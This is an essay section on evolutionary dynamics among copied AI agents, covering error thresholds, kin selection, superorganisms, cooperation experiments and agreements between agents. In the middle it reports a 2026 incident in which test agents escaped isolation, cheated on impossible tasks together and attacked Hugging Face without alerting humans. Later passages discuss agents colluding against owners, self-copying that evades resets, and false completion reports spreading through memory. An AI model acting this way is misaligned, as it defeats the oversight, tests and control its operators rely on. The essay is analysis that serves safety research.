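Designers who anticipate selection can also produce its effects before it acts. A designer might care only about good software but predict that users will abandon any agent that doesn't promote itself. An agent nobody runs writes no software, so this designer has a reason to build a successor that promotes itself. If enough designers reason this way, the population shifts towards self-promotion without any lineage dying out.

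## Populations of identical copies

Most AI agents start as identical copies of other agents. An operator who needs a thousand agents starts the same files a thousand times, so all of them begin with the same weights, instructions and tools. Spiegelman's RNA could not reproduce this exactly because the replicase that copied it made mistakes. Even a tube that started with one sequence soon held many slightly different versions of it. Such mistakes limit how much information a replicator can carry.

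### The error threshold

The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out this limit in 1971. Suppose the fittest sequence in a population has L sites, and copying gets each site wrong with probability u. The fittest sequence makes σ copies in the time an average competitor makes one.

A copy has no errors with probability (1 − u)^L, which is close to e^(−uL) when u is small. The fittest sequence therefore makes about σe^(−uL) perfect copies for each copy that a competitor makes. It keeps its place only if that number is greater than 1, which means

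**L < ln σ / u**

With σ = 10 and one error per thousand sites, the maximum length is 2.303 / 0.001, or about 2,300 sites. In a longer sequence, mutation destroys perfect copies faster than the sequence's advantage replaces them, and the population loses the information. Raising the advantage σ from 10 to 100 only doubles the maximum, while cutting the error rate to a tenth multiplies it by ten. With σ = 10, a genome as long as Qβ's 3,600 units would need an error rate below about 0.00064 per site. These figures are rough because the derivation treats all competitors as equally fit and ignores mutations that restore the original sequence.

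The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, take up 16 trillion bits. If a computer miscopied one bit in a trillion, each copy would contain 16 errors on average, and only about one copy in nine million would be perfect.

Computers avoid this by sending a file in blocks, each with a checksum, a short number calculated from the block's contents. The receiving computer repeats the calculation and requests the block again if the numbers differ. With blocks of a million bits, the sender would have to resend about 16 of the 16 million blocks. A longer file takes proportionally more time but arrives just as accurately. Eigen's limit applies when faulty copies compete with good ones, but here the computer discards faulty blocks before anyone runs the program.

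### Selection between lineages

The selection term in the Price equation is zero among exact copies, but it can still be large in a population that contains several lineages. To see this, split the covariance in two:

**Cov(w, z) = Cov(W, Z) + the average of Cov(w, z) within lineages**

Here w is a copy's relative fitness (f / f̄ in the earlier notation), z is its trait value, and W and Z are its lineage's averages of w and z. Larger lineages count for more in both parts. If every lineage consists of exact copies, the last part is zero and all selection takes place between lineages.

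Suppose there are 6,000 copies of agent A, which spends 20% of its resources on copying, and 4,000 copies of agent B, which spends 60%. The average share spent on copying is 36%. If an operator deleted a thousand A's and started another thousand from one surviving A, the average would still be 36%, even though one copy had a thousand offspring and many had none. If customers switch from A to B until there are 4,000 A's and 6,000 B's, the average rises to 44%.

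The amount of variation in a population of copied agents depends on the number of lineages, not the number of copies. If a million agents are copied from five models, selection has only five alternatives to act on. Chance also matters more when there are so few, since one company's bankruptcy could remove a fifth of them regardless of how good its model is.

### Replicators built not to evolve

Faithful copying usually helps evolution by letting the effects of selection accumulate. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, argued that engineers could also use it to stop evolution. Perry Metzger had written that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competing actors pass on their characteristics, and Yudkowsky replied by asking how much pressure there is.

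Corporations compete, sometimes found new corporations and sometimes die, but a spin-off resembles its parent only loosely. If the resemblance fades within four generations, the effects of earlier selection are lost. DNA has about one error per hundred million bases per generation, which is accurate enough for a gene with a 3% advantage to spread through a population over 768 generations, after which another gene can build on it. Bankruptcy removes badly run firms, but Yudkowsky compares this to short-lived stars vanishing from the night sky, which doesn't make future stars last longer. He attributes the complex features of corporations mainly to the people who design them.

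His other example is nanodevices, hypothetical molecular machines that could copy themselves with the fidelity that corporations lack. But the Foresight Institute had proposed encrypting their copying instructions so that changing one bit would scramble the whole text, leaving a mutant with useless instructions instead of slightly different ones.

Some errors could still be copied, as when a robot arm missing an atom builds another arm missing the same atom. Yudkowsky supposes that this defect lets a device copy itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000. The defect correlates perfectly with speed, but the difference in speed is so small that their covariance is almost zero. The faster line would need about 100 million rounds of copying to double its numbers relative to the rest. The devices would run out of matter long before then, since fewer than 270 doublings of a single atom would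 use up all the atoms in the visible universe.

Yudkowsky ends with a more demanding list of conditions than Lewontin's. Traits and reproduction must both vary substantially, and the link between them must persist. Heredity must be faithful over many generations. New individuals must often make up a large part of the population, and all this must continue through many rounds. Under these conditions, he says, selection is strong enough to produce complex adaptations.

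An AI company could apply the same idea by signing its agents' files cryptographically and setting its computers to reject any file without a valid signature. This would stop unauthorised changes to the signed files on computers that check signatures, but not changes to an unsigned memory file that the agent writes for itself.

A reader of the essay objected, more seriously, that harm may not require complex adaptations. If nanodevices keep copying until a separate circuit stops them, one mutation that disables the circuit is enough to start exponential growth. An agent that ignored a limit on copying could likewise spread without many generations of improvement. Encryption makes such an accident rarer, but Yudkowsky's point about the number of generations does not apply to it.

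### Where differences return

Copies of an agent begin to differ soon after they start. Selection depends on whether those differences pass to the next copy.

| Difference | How it arises | Whether a new copy has it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Each copy records different events | Yes, if the operator copies the saved memory; no, if the operator starts again from the original files |
| Instructions | People or other agents give different orders | Yes, if the orders travel with the agent |
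| Fine-tuning | Further training changes the weights | Yes; the result is a new branch of the lineage |
| Tools | One copy has a browser or a payment account that another lacks | Only if the new copy gets the same access |
| Position | Copies have different tasks, budgets and contacts | Usually not |

A difference between copies that isn't inherited can affect which copies multiply without changing the population in the long run. Suppose half the copies of an agent receive a budget of 1 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) and the other half receive 3 million. Each copy leaves new copies in proportion to its budget, so the copies with 3 million leave three quarters of the next generation. If budgets were heritable, the average would rise from 2 million to 2.5 million. But if the operator again gives each budget to half of the new copies, the average stays at 2 million. In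 the Price equation, the selection term is +0.5 million and the transmission term is −0.5 million.

Memory is different because an operator may choose to keep it. If a company restarts its agents every morning from the saved memory of whichever agent finished the most work the day before, that agent's notes spread to the whole population. The notes may contain a useful command, or they may lead agents to report unfinished work as finished. If the company instead restarts every agent from the original files, neither the command nor the false reporting carries over to the next day.

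### Relatedness and goals

Besides limiting selection, exact copying might make agents unusually cooperative. Biologists explain much of the self-sacrifice in nature by Hamilton's rule, which W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. Selection favours helping a relative when

**rB > C**

where C is the cost to the helper and B the benefit to the relative, both measured in offspring, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/8 for first cousins and 1 for clones. An animal that gives up 10 offspring must bring a sibling more than 20 for the sacrifice to pay off genetically, but needs to bring a clone only more than 10.

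Hamilton's rule concerns what spreads in competition with something else, so the benefit of self-sacrifice must go to relatives more than to rivals. Even for AI copies with r = 1, it is not enough that the others gain more than the helper loses. Yudkowsky gives the example of a "Frodo gene" that saves its whole species from extinction. The gene becomes no more common, because those without it benefit equally. Similarly, in a population made up entirely of one agent's copies, self-sacrifice cannot spread at the expense of anything else. Selection can favour it only when lineages compete and the helper's own lineage gets the benefit.

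The rule also doesn't describe motives. Animals that care for their young do so because selection favored that concern in their ancestors over many generations. Today's AI agents get their goals from training and instructions, and agents with the same weights can have rival goals.

Exact copies of an agent can still compete if each has a goal that refers to itself. If the only goal of two copies is "maximise my own reward", "my" refers to a different agent in each, so they compete for any block of computing time that only one of them can have. If their goal is instead to reduce deaths from malaria, both want the computing time to go to whichever copy will use it better. A shared goal of this kind can also unite agents with different weights, though they may need agreements to settle their remaining disagreements.

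### Superorganisms

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) examined what would happen if lineages of whole brain emulations competed. These emulations are hypothetical, copyable programs that reproduce a human brain closely enough to do a person's job. He uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he applied the argument to intelligent software in general.

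Such a group could work in ways that self-concerned emulations would resist:

- It could save a worker's state at a moment of peak productivity. For each short task, it would start a copy from that state and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.
- It could train thousands or millions of copies by different methods, use the best as the starting point for the next round, and delete the rest.
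- It could test one saved version exhaustively for loyalty and then run as many copies as it needed. Since different experiences might change the copies' values, each would consent to deletion before it drifted far.

Competition would make the lineages with these advantages more numerous. People would keep making copies until an emulation's wages barely covered the cost of its hardware. Even a modest gain in productivity would then let one lineage outbid the others for computing power. Shulman concludes that superorganisms would dominate an unregulated market, and that countries that banned them might fall behind those that didn't. He also thinks a large force of identical, loyal copies could enforce an arms-control treaty or a permanent dictatorship.

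The argument is strongest for copied humans, many of whom would object to deletion. Operators routinely stop and restart AI agents, so they can run agents from saved states without first selecting for willingness to be deleted. If no lineage resists deletion, accepting it gives none of them an advantage. Shulman's point about stable shared aims still applies, because lineages could differ in how reliably their copies work together.

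Shulman mentions multicellular life as another case in which the benefits of cooperation drove evolution. The trillions of cells in a human body descend from one fertilised egg and have nearly the same genes. Skin cells die to form a protective layer and leave no descendants, but copies of their genes reach the next generation through eggs and sperm. In some aphid species that reproduce by cloning, some of the clones become sterile soldiers that defend the others.

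Cancer shows how such cooperation can fail. Cells mutate as a body grows and repairs itself, and selection within the body can favour a mutation that makes a cell divide faster, even if it kills the body. Selection between bodies favours defences against cancer. For example, damaged cells often destroy themselves, and each new body starts from a single cell, so it doesn't inherit the mutations that its parents' skin or liver cells acquired.

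Resetting an agent to a saved state works like that fresh start. An agent would resemble a cancer if its memory changed so that it used the lineage's computing power to multiply itself. A reset would remove the change, unless it had already entered the saved state or the agent had copied itself elsewhere. Such a change might arise more easily than cancer, which usually takes several mutations. A single misleading message might change an agent's behaviour, and the same message may work on the other copies.

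### Models told that they are playing against themselves

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) used a public goods game to test whether recognising a copy makes a language model more cooperative. In each of 20 rounds, two players received 10 points each and chose how many to put in a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally. If one player contributed 8 points and the other 2, the first ended the round with 10 points and the second with 16.

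For each point a player contributed, it lost 0.2 points after receiving its share of the pot, and the other player gained 0.8. A player that cared only about its own points would therefore keep everything. If both did that, each would earn 10 points a round, whereas each would earn 16 if both contributed everything. A copy has two possible reasons to contribute. It may value the other copy's points as much as its own, or it may be selfish but expect the other copy to make the same choice.

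Long and Teplica paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. They told each model to prioritise the common good or its own payoff, or gave it neither instruction, and ran 200 games for each combination. In 100 of these games, they told each model that its opponent was "another AI agent". In the other 100, they named the model itself as its opponent, although it was still playing the other model in its pair.

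Their second study repeated the first with reworded instructions, without reminding the models every round whom they were playing or asking for their reasoning before they chose. The table shows how many more points per round each model contributed when told it was playing against itself.

| Model | Study 1, both told to serve the common good | Study 1, both told to be selfish | Study 2, both told to serve the common good | Study 2, both told to be selfish |
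|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | +2.98 | −0.47 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | +3.25 | −0.26 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +1.96 | +0.35 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | +2.64 | −0.08 | −0.63 |

In the first study, playing against supposed copies of themselves made selfish models more generous and public-spirited models less generous. Long and Teplica suggest that public-spirited models may have become wary of an equally capable opponent. But most of the effect disappeared in the second study, and some of it reversed. Repeated reminders about the rules and the opponent may have caused part of the original effect. Sonnet 4 sometimes remarked on them, and in one game it complained of a "SEVENTH reminder".

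Only the third study used real copies. Four copies of one model played together, with 50 games for each combination of instruction and description of the opponents. When told to serve the common good, Sonnet 4 contributed up to nearly 2.5 points more if it was also told that the other players were copies, and Llama 4 contributed up to 1.5 points more. When told to be selfish, Qwen3 also contributed up to 2.5 points more, but Llama 4 contributed less. GPT-4o showed no significant difference.

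Every player in the third study was a copy, whatever the models were told, so the study measured the effect of the description and not of playing with a copy. The results give some support to the idea that well-intentioned models cooperate more with known copies, but no pattern held for all four models. Long and Teplica call the game a toy setting. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and could not communicate with each other.

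### Cooperation in the Hugging Face incident

A much larger case came in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to use a shared message board, and about 700 of these took part in an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how the agents worked together. METR evaluates AI systems, and it investigated the case with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

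The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of one internal OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. They shared discoveries, divided up work and left notes for later agents. Many had impossible tasks, so they worked together to find a way to get a passing score by cheating.

Agents with the same weights took on very different roles. The agent that started the board handed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task but a much larger budget. The newcomer became a coordinator and, while active, sent about 10% of all the work assignments on the board.

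Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that agents recruited "sacrificial" volunteers to end their runs deliberately so that the rest could learn how the test worked. METR found that many agents explained their actions as helping their "peers". It noticed no agents free-riding on others' work and only a few explicit trades.

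The volunteers often had little to lose. Many had almost no budget left, or believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One with a large budget hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent abandoned its own risky experiment because the likely benefit did not justify the danger to its task. In Hamilton's rule, the volunteers usually had a small C, so the incident provides little evidence about whether a copy would give up something it valued highly.

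Some of the roughly 500 agents on the board that stayed out of the attack had finished their runs before it began, and others worked on different projects. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined. METR describes one agent that declined because it judged the activity malicious. A few agents considered alerting a human, but METR found none that did.

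Shared weights are only one possible explanation for this cooperation. The agents wanted the same kind of result, and one agent's passing score did not prevent another's, so sharing a discovery usually did not hurt the agent that shared it. A researcher also told METR that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents in some cases, and some agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions. Testing whether copies cooperate because they are copies would require giving them conflicting goals or a prize that only one could win. METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts. It expects that these agents made errors it did not catch, and warns that they may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated.

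Even with compatible goals, the agents interfered with each other's work. They sometimes changed shared files that others relied on. One agent announced a risky plan and allowed about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. Another accidentally posted under the wrong name and set off an action nobody intended. Because any agent could write under any name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of July 13, at least 19 agents had posted keys for checking their signatures.

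## Agreements among agents with different goals

Lineages with different goals can both benefit from spending less on competition. Suppose two lineages control 50 units of computing power each and spend 60% of it on getting themselves copied. Neither gains on the other, and each has 20 units left for its own goals. If both spent 20%, they would still be equal and each would have 40 units left. But a lineage that cut back alone would lose share to the other in every generation, as type A did to type B in the earlier example.

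RNA strands in this position can only keep competing, but agents can foresee the waste and negotiate. If they agree to put 20% of their effort into copying and keep to it, their fitness is equal and selection no longer favours copying effort.

### Bostrom's case for coordination at the highest level

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what might happen without such an agreement. He imagined a future in which minds compete for resources and can copy and redesign themselves. Some spend part of their time on art, humour or play for its own sake, while others spend all of it on work and growth. Unless these activities help a mind compete, the minds that only work and grow gradually take over. In his bleakest scenario, minds hand one function after another to more efficient specialised modules until nobody is left who has experiences.

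A mind that refuses to compete only becomes a smaller share of the population. Bostrom therefore argued that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changes which traits are favored, for instance by taxing minds that exist only to grow. Such a policy requires a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy.

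Humanity has already been through at least one race that few people would have chosen. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the example of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming spread because farming societies had more people and tended to win fights over land.

Assadi thinks something short of a world government might prevent a repeat. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, stopped overfishing by themselves. They limited the number of licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots, moved one spot over each day, and did their own monitoring and enforcement. A strong advantage for defence over attack could also help, because communities could then ignore more competitive neighbours. Assadi finds it difficult to see how people could avoid an unchosen future without at least one of a world government, coordination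 like Alanya's, or a strong defensive advantage. This weakens Bostrom's conclusion but doesn't overturn it. Coordination can come from more than one authority, as long as it deals with everyone who could win by staying out.

### Keeping an agreement through repeated play

An agreement is worth little if each party does better by breaking it. Game theorists study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a race between lineages, cooperating means holding back and defecting means racing. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, use the traditional payoffs:

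- T = 5 for defecting while the other cooperates (the temptation);
- R = 3 each if both cooperate (the reward);
- P = 1 each if both defect (the punishment);
- S = 0 for cooperating while the other defects.

In a single round, defecting pays more whatever the other player does. Repetition can change that. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever, and let δ be the probability that another round follows. A player that always cooperates expects R/(1 − δ) in total. A player that defects now expects T once and P in every later round, which comes to T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation pays at least as well when

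**δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)**

With these payoffs the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. If δ is 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5. If δ is 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.7.

An agent that expects its operator to delete it after one task has a δ near zero, unless it cares what happens to its lineage and other agents hold the lineage responsible for the agent's record. A known final round also undermines cooperation, because both players have reason to defect in that round, and therefore in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

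In a race for growth, one round of cheating may give the cheat extra computing power that it keeps, so the temptation includes all the later gains, which the formula leaves out. If these gains raised T from 5 to 9, the threshold would rise to 0.75. If the cheat grew too large for anyone to punish, no δ would be high enough.

### Agreements between programs that read each other

Programs that can read each other's code can cooperate even if they meet only once. In Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), each player submits a program to play the prisoner's dilemma on its behalf. The program compares its own text with that of the other player's program, cooperates if the two are identical, and otherwise defects.

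When both players submit this program, both get 3. A player that submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1. Neither can gain by changing its program alone, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved a similar result for any number of players. The identical programs carry out an agreed plan. If one player's program differs, the others switch to the actions that hold that player's payoff as low as possible. The plan can be any that gives each player at least as much as it could get when the others act against it in this way. Agents with different goals could use the method, because only their negotiating programs need to match.

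Comparing agents' code as text is fragile, since renaming a variable turns cooperation into defection. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) used proofs instead in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, so their agents could cooperate without having the same code. But Glass (2026) points out in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that this has worked only for agents written in a special-purpose logic. In a 2013 tournament that gave ordinary programs each other's source code, the top three finishers ignored it and played randomly.

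A program can also simulate the other player and copy its choice. Two such programs would simulate each other forever, so each needs a small chance, say 5%, of cooperating without simulating the other. The chain of simulations then ends after 20 steps on average, and both programs always cooperate. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proves that such methods support many agreements, but not all of Tennenholtz's unless the programs share a source of random numbers.

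AI agents face two further obstacles to such agreements. First, the code an agent shows has to be the code it runs, and nobody can yet read a large model's intentions from its weights the way they can read a short program. Second, a lineage can redesign itself, so an agreement that binds today's version may not bind its successor. The parties would have to check every new version or give up some freedom to redesign.

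### Enforcement and its cost

Where parties cannot read each other's code, they can inspect and punish. If cheating brings a gain G, inspectors catch it with probability p, and the penalty is F, a party that cares about its average result keeps the agreement when

**p × F > G**

Suppose secret copying gains a lineage 10 units of computing power and inspectors catch one case in five. To deter it, the penalty must exceed 50 units. If a lineage has only 40 units to lose, inspectors would have to catch more than a quarter of cases.

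The penalty must also harm something the agent cares about. Members of Shulman's superorganisms accept deletion for the sake of the group, so deleting one copy would not deter them, but cutting the whole lineage's computing power might.

Parties may refuse inspection because it would expose secrets that a rival could use. Assadi describes a similar problem in bargaining, where a state may be unable to prove its strength without helping its opponents. He suggests that future cryptography might let the state release only the information that the bargain depends on. If such methods also worked for inspections, parties would have less reason to refuse inspection. Somebody also has to pay for the inspections and punishments, and each party would prefer that the others pay.

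### The outsider problem

All these mechanisms work on parties that have joined the agreement or that its members can punish. Suppose a coalition holds 99% of all resources and restrains its growth. One outsider holds the remaining 1% and grows 10% faster per period. The outsider catches up after n periods, where

1.1ⁿ = 99, so n = ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48.

The change is easy to overlook for a long time. The outsider's share rises from 1% to about 1.1% in the first period and reaches only 9% after 24 periods, but it is about 99% after 96.

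| Outsider's starting share | Growth advantage per period | Periods until it matches the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 48 |
| 0.01% | 10% | 97 |
| 1% | 1% | 462 |

Cutting the holdouts' starting resources to a hundredth only doubles the delay before they overtake the coalition, while cutting their growth advantage to a tenth makes the delay nearly ten times as long. A coalition therefore gains more from reducing the growth its members give up through restraint than from signing up the last few small holdouts, unless it can exclude them altogether.

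The earlier the coalition acts, the less it has to deny the outsider. To cancel the outsider's advantage in the first period, it has to deny the outsider resources equal to about a tenth of one percent of the coalition's own. By the 24th period, the amount is ten times larger. But acting early requires finding the outsider while it is still small, which means watching everyone. The coalition also needs control over something the outsider cannot do without, such as chips or electricity.

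The calculation assumes the outsider can grow into unclaimed resources. If the coalition's members already own everything and can defend it easily, the outsider has nowhere to expand. Members can also give up their restraint and match the outsider's growth, which protects their share but brings back the waste the agreement was meant to end.

### How evolution has policed cheats

Formerly independent replicators have solved similar problems several times without foresight. Genes joined into chromosomes, and a free-living bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies our cells with energy. Biologists call such events major evolutionary transitions when the parts come to reproduce as one individual. Some transitions join relatives, as when the descendants of one cell form a body. Those that join unrelated partners, such as the bacterium and its host, more closely resemble an agreement among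 agents with different goals.

*Fruit of Preterition*, an essay on natural selection and agency, lists three abilities that such a group needs. It must keep out cheats from outside, police cheats that arise inside, and suppress competition among its members. Honeybees show the second ability. Workers can lay eggs, but other workers usually eat those eggs. Egg and sperm production shows the third. Each of an animal's two copies of a chromosome normally has the same chance of getting into a given egg or sperm, so a gene cannot easily spread at the expense of its partner copy.

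Selection between groups can outweigh differences in growth rate within them. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes an experiment with 60 small communities of bacteria. Each began with equal numbers of red and green cells that differed only in their fluorescent protein, though the green cells turned out to grow faster. Every 48 hours, the experimenters kept 30 communities and used two samples of about 100 cells from each to start the next 60. When they chose the 30 at random, only green cells remained after 35 rounds. When they chose the communities closest to an even mix, the slower-growing red cells survived. The mix lasted because the experimenters decided which communities would reproduce, not because the bacteria had made an agreement.

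Natural selection between groups can only suppress cheating within them when there are enough groups. As a rough rule, chance outweighs any fitness difference smaller than 1/N in a population of N. *Fruit of Preterition* uses this rule to estimate which kinds of cheating persist. A member that gains a fitness advantage s by doing r × s damage to its group can prosper if s is greater than 1/(total number of members) and r × s is less than 1/(number of groups). With 10,000 agents in 5 coalitions and r = 1, this covers any advantage between 0.01% and 20%. Selection between the five coalitions would hardly ever remove such cheats, so the coalitions would have to catch them deliberately.

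Agents have an advantage here because they can design rules against cheating instead of waiting for them to evolve. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, expects that partnerships between people and independently reproducing AI lineages would need such rules as well, because the lineages' interests could diverge from ours. Keeping those interests aligned would take policing, sanctions or a free choice of partners.

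### Experiments with language models

Since at least 2023, experimenters have tested whether language models cooperate. In 2024, Vallinder and Hughes had agents play a donation game in which the recipient gets twice what the donor gives up. The richest agents survived to the next generation, and new agents could learn from their strategies. Groups running Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned much more than groups running GPT-4o, so the outcome depended heavily on the model.

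Piatti and colleagues built GovSim the same year. In it, a group of agents shares a renewable resource, such as fish in a lake, and can discuss how to manage it. *Theory of Scene* (2026) uses a version without discussion, in which the pool holds up to 100 units. After each round's harvest, the remaining units double, up to that limit, and the pool collapses if it falls below 5. Five agents can therefore take 10 units each every round without running out. If one of them takes 30 instead, the pool stands at 60 after the first round, and the same harvests empty it in the second.

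Most models in Piatti and colleagues' tests failed to sustain the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of these failures to poor reasoning about the long-term consequences of harvesting. But tests done since Piatti and colleagues' don't show that better reasoners do better. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) tested models in a public goods game where they could choose to join an institution whose members can give up some of their own payoff to punish free-riders. Models built for reasoning more often opted out of this punishment and contributed little, which left both them and their groups worse off. According to *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), capable models can fail to coordinate even when doing so requires no sacrifice.

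Rules that change the incentives have done more for cooperation than better reasoning. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six models in every possible match-up on four social dilemmas. In single rounds without additional rules, all six defected throughout. The experimenters then added one of four mechanisms:

- Repetition: the same players meet again and remember past rounds.
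- Reputation: players change partners but see each new partner's record.
- Mediation: a player can let a mediator choose for it, and everyone knows the mediator's rule in advance.
- Contracts: players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

Contracts and mediation worked best. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A contract could require a lone defector to give the cooperator 2. Defecting against a cooperator then gives 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector gives 2 instead of 0, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. A mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and defect for a player who delegates alone. This works like Tennenholtz's program, but with a trusted third party in place of readable code.

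Repeated interaction led to cooperation, but cooperation fell sharply when partners varied. This suggests that repetition would support less cooperation in large populations, where most agents would rarely meet the same partner twice.

Tewolde and colleagues also let models with above-average payoffs become more common. Under the four mechanisms, this selection increased cooperation by a significant margin. Selection for individual payoff favoured cooperators once the rules rewarded cooperation. But the experimenters guaranteed that the contracts would be honoured and that the mediator would follow its rule, and agents outside the laboratory would need somebody to provide the same guarantees.

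Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether models could do without such a guarantor by reading each other's code. They showed language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when revealing class names and comments were removed, and 84% when every name was scrambled.

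Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents running Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other, and let each agent see its opponent's previous program before writing the next. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some also to avoid deception, and some to deceive where it helped. They calculated which type would spread from the average payoffs. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive type could become stable. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take each other's coins, the agents told only to maximise their payoff always took over. Honest cooperators were therefore not guaranteed to win, even with only two players and complete transparency.

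Glass replaced code with strategies written in ordinary English. One player, the dictator, reads the other's strategy and either splits 60 points equally or keeps them all. A language model makes this choice by applying the dictator's strategy. Among nine strategies, the best scorer shared only with those that would share with it. The strategy that always shared came eighth, and the one that never shared came last. The design favours cooperation because Glass gives points diminishing value, so a player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as the dictator loses by giving one. He also wrote the strategies himself, and a different set might have produced a different ranking.

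In his analysis, agreements also face a slower threat. Once all the cheats are gone, agents that always share do as well as those that share only with cooperators. Selection then no longer maintains the habit of checking, so it can fade by chance, and the next cheat can exploit the agents that don't check. One of the nine strategies guards against this by refusing to share with anyone who shares with cheats, which means punishing the most generous agents.

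### Collusion against owners

The abilities that let agents stop a wasteful race also let them work together against the people who run them. If a company has one agent check another's work, both may do best when the checker approves everything. The agents in the Hugging Face incident cooperated to cheat on a test. Agents can also collude without communicating. In a 2020 study by the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues, simple learning algorithms that set prices in a simulated market learned to keep them above the competitive level. They punished a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, then gradually returned to high prices.

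Owners can make collusion among agents harder to sustain. Suppose an agent scores 5 for betraying a partner that cooperates, 3 when both cooperate and 1 when both betray. Threats of future punishment then cannot sustain collusion if the agents have less than a 50% chance of meeting again, so an owner can discourage it by regularly changing the agents' partners and clearing their memories. An owner can also reward agents for reporting each other, which gives them more reason to break an agreement. But these measures also make it harder for agents to reach agreements that people would welcome, such as a limit on copying. An owner who wants to prevent collusion but allow beneficial agreements has to supervise what agents agree on, as competition authorities do when they allow firms to set common safety standards but not common prices.

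### Selection between coalitions

Agreements are more likely to shift selection from agents to coalitions than to end it. Suppose there are two coalitions of equal size, and members of one have agreed to spend 20% of their resources on copying, while members of the other have agreed to spend 50%. Everyone keeps their agreement, so there is no selection on copying effort within either coalition. But if the first coalition's fitness is 1.0 and the second's is 1.25, the second makes up 56% of the next generation, and average copying effort rises from 35% to 36.7%. The coalitions would also compete on traits that a single agent doesn't have, such as how well they catch cheats and attract new members.

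Selection between coalitions stops only when one coalition holds nearly everything and can keep newcomers out, a situation Bostrom calls a singleton. Its members could still compete in ways that the agreement doesn't cover. If they are not allowed to copy themselves faster, they can seek influence over whoever divides up the computing power, and those who are good at this will gain a larger share.

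A singleton would also have to last. Assadi notes that a world government that fell apart after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time that Earth can support life. AI might make a singleton more durable than any human government, because AI systems need not age, error correction can preserve their goals, and their operators can reset them if those goals drift.

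## Owners who decide which systems run

The agents in the last few examples decided for themselves how much to copy. In practice, the owner who supplies an agent's computing power can delete it, replace it or start a thousand more. If owners use this control well, they can breed agents much as farmers breed cattle. Since 2023, philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have argued over how much control owners have and whether competition takes it away.

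### Hendrycks on competition between owners

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks expects competition to leave owners with little real choice. His paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) rests on the premises that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that competition among companies and armed forces may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development. He calls behaviour selfish if it helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males because the mothers are then ready to mate again sooner.

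Hendrycks argues that AI agents will easily meet Lewontin's conditions. Customers want different things, so agents vary. Developers reuse code, data and designs, so new agents resemble old ones. And people adopt some agents more widely than others.

Suppose one company tells its agents never to break the law, while another tells them only to avoid getting caught. The lax company's agents can do everything the strict company's agents can, plus some profitable things that are illegal. If the authorities rarely catch them, the lax company grows and its rivals copy its agents. Eventually most agents are willing to break the law, even if most owners would have preferred agents that obey it.

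Hendrycks expects other traits to spread in the same way. Agents that become entangled in a company's daily work last longer because their owner can't easily do without them. Customers also choose agents that seem more useful than they are. He thinks competition has already made AI less safe. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but they understand much less about the deep learning systems that came later.

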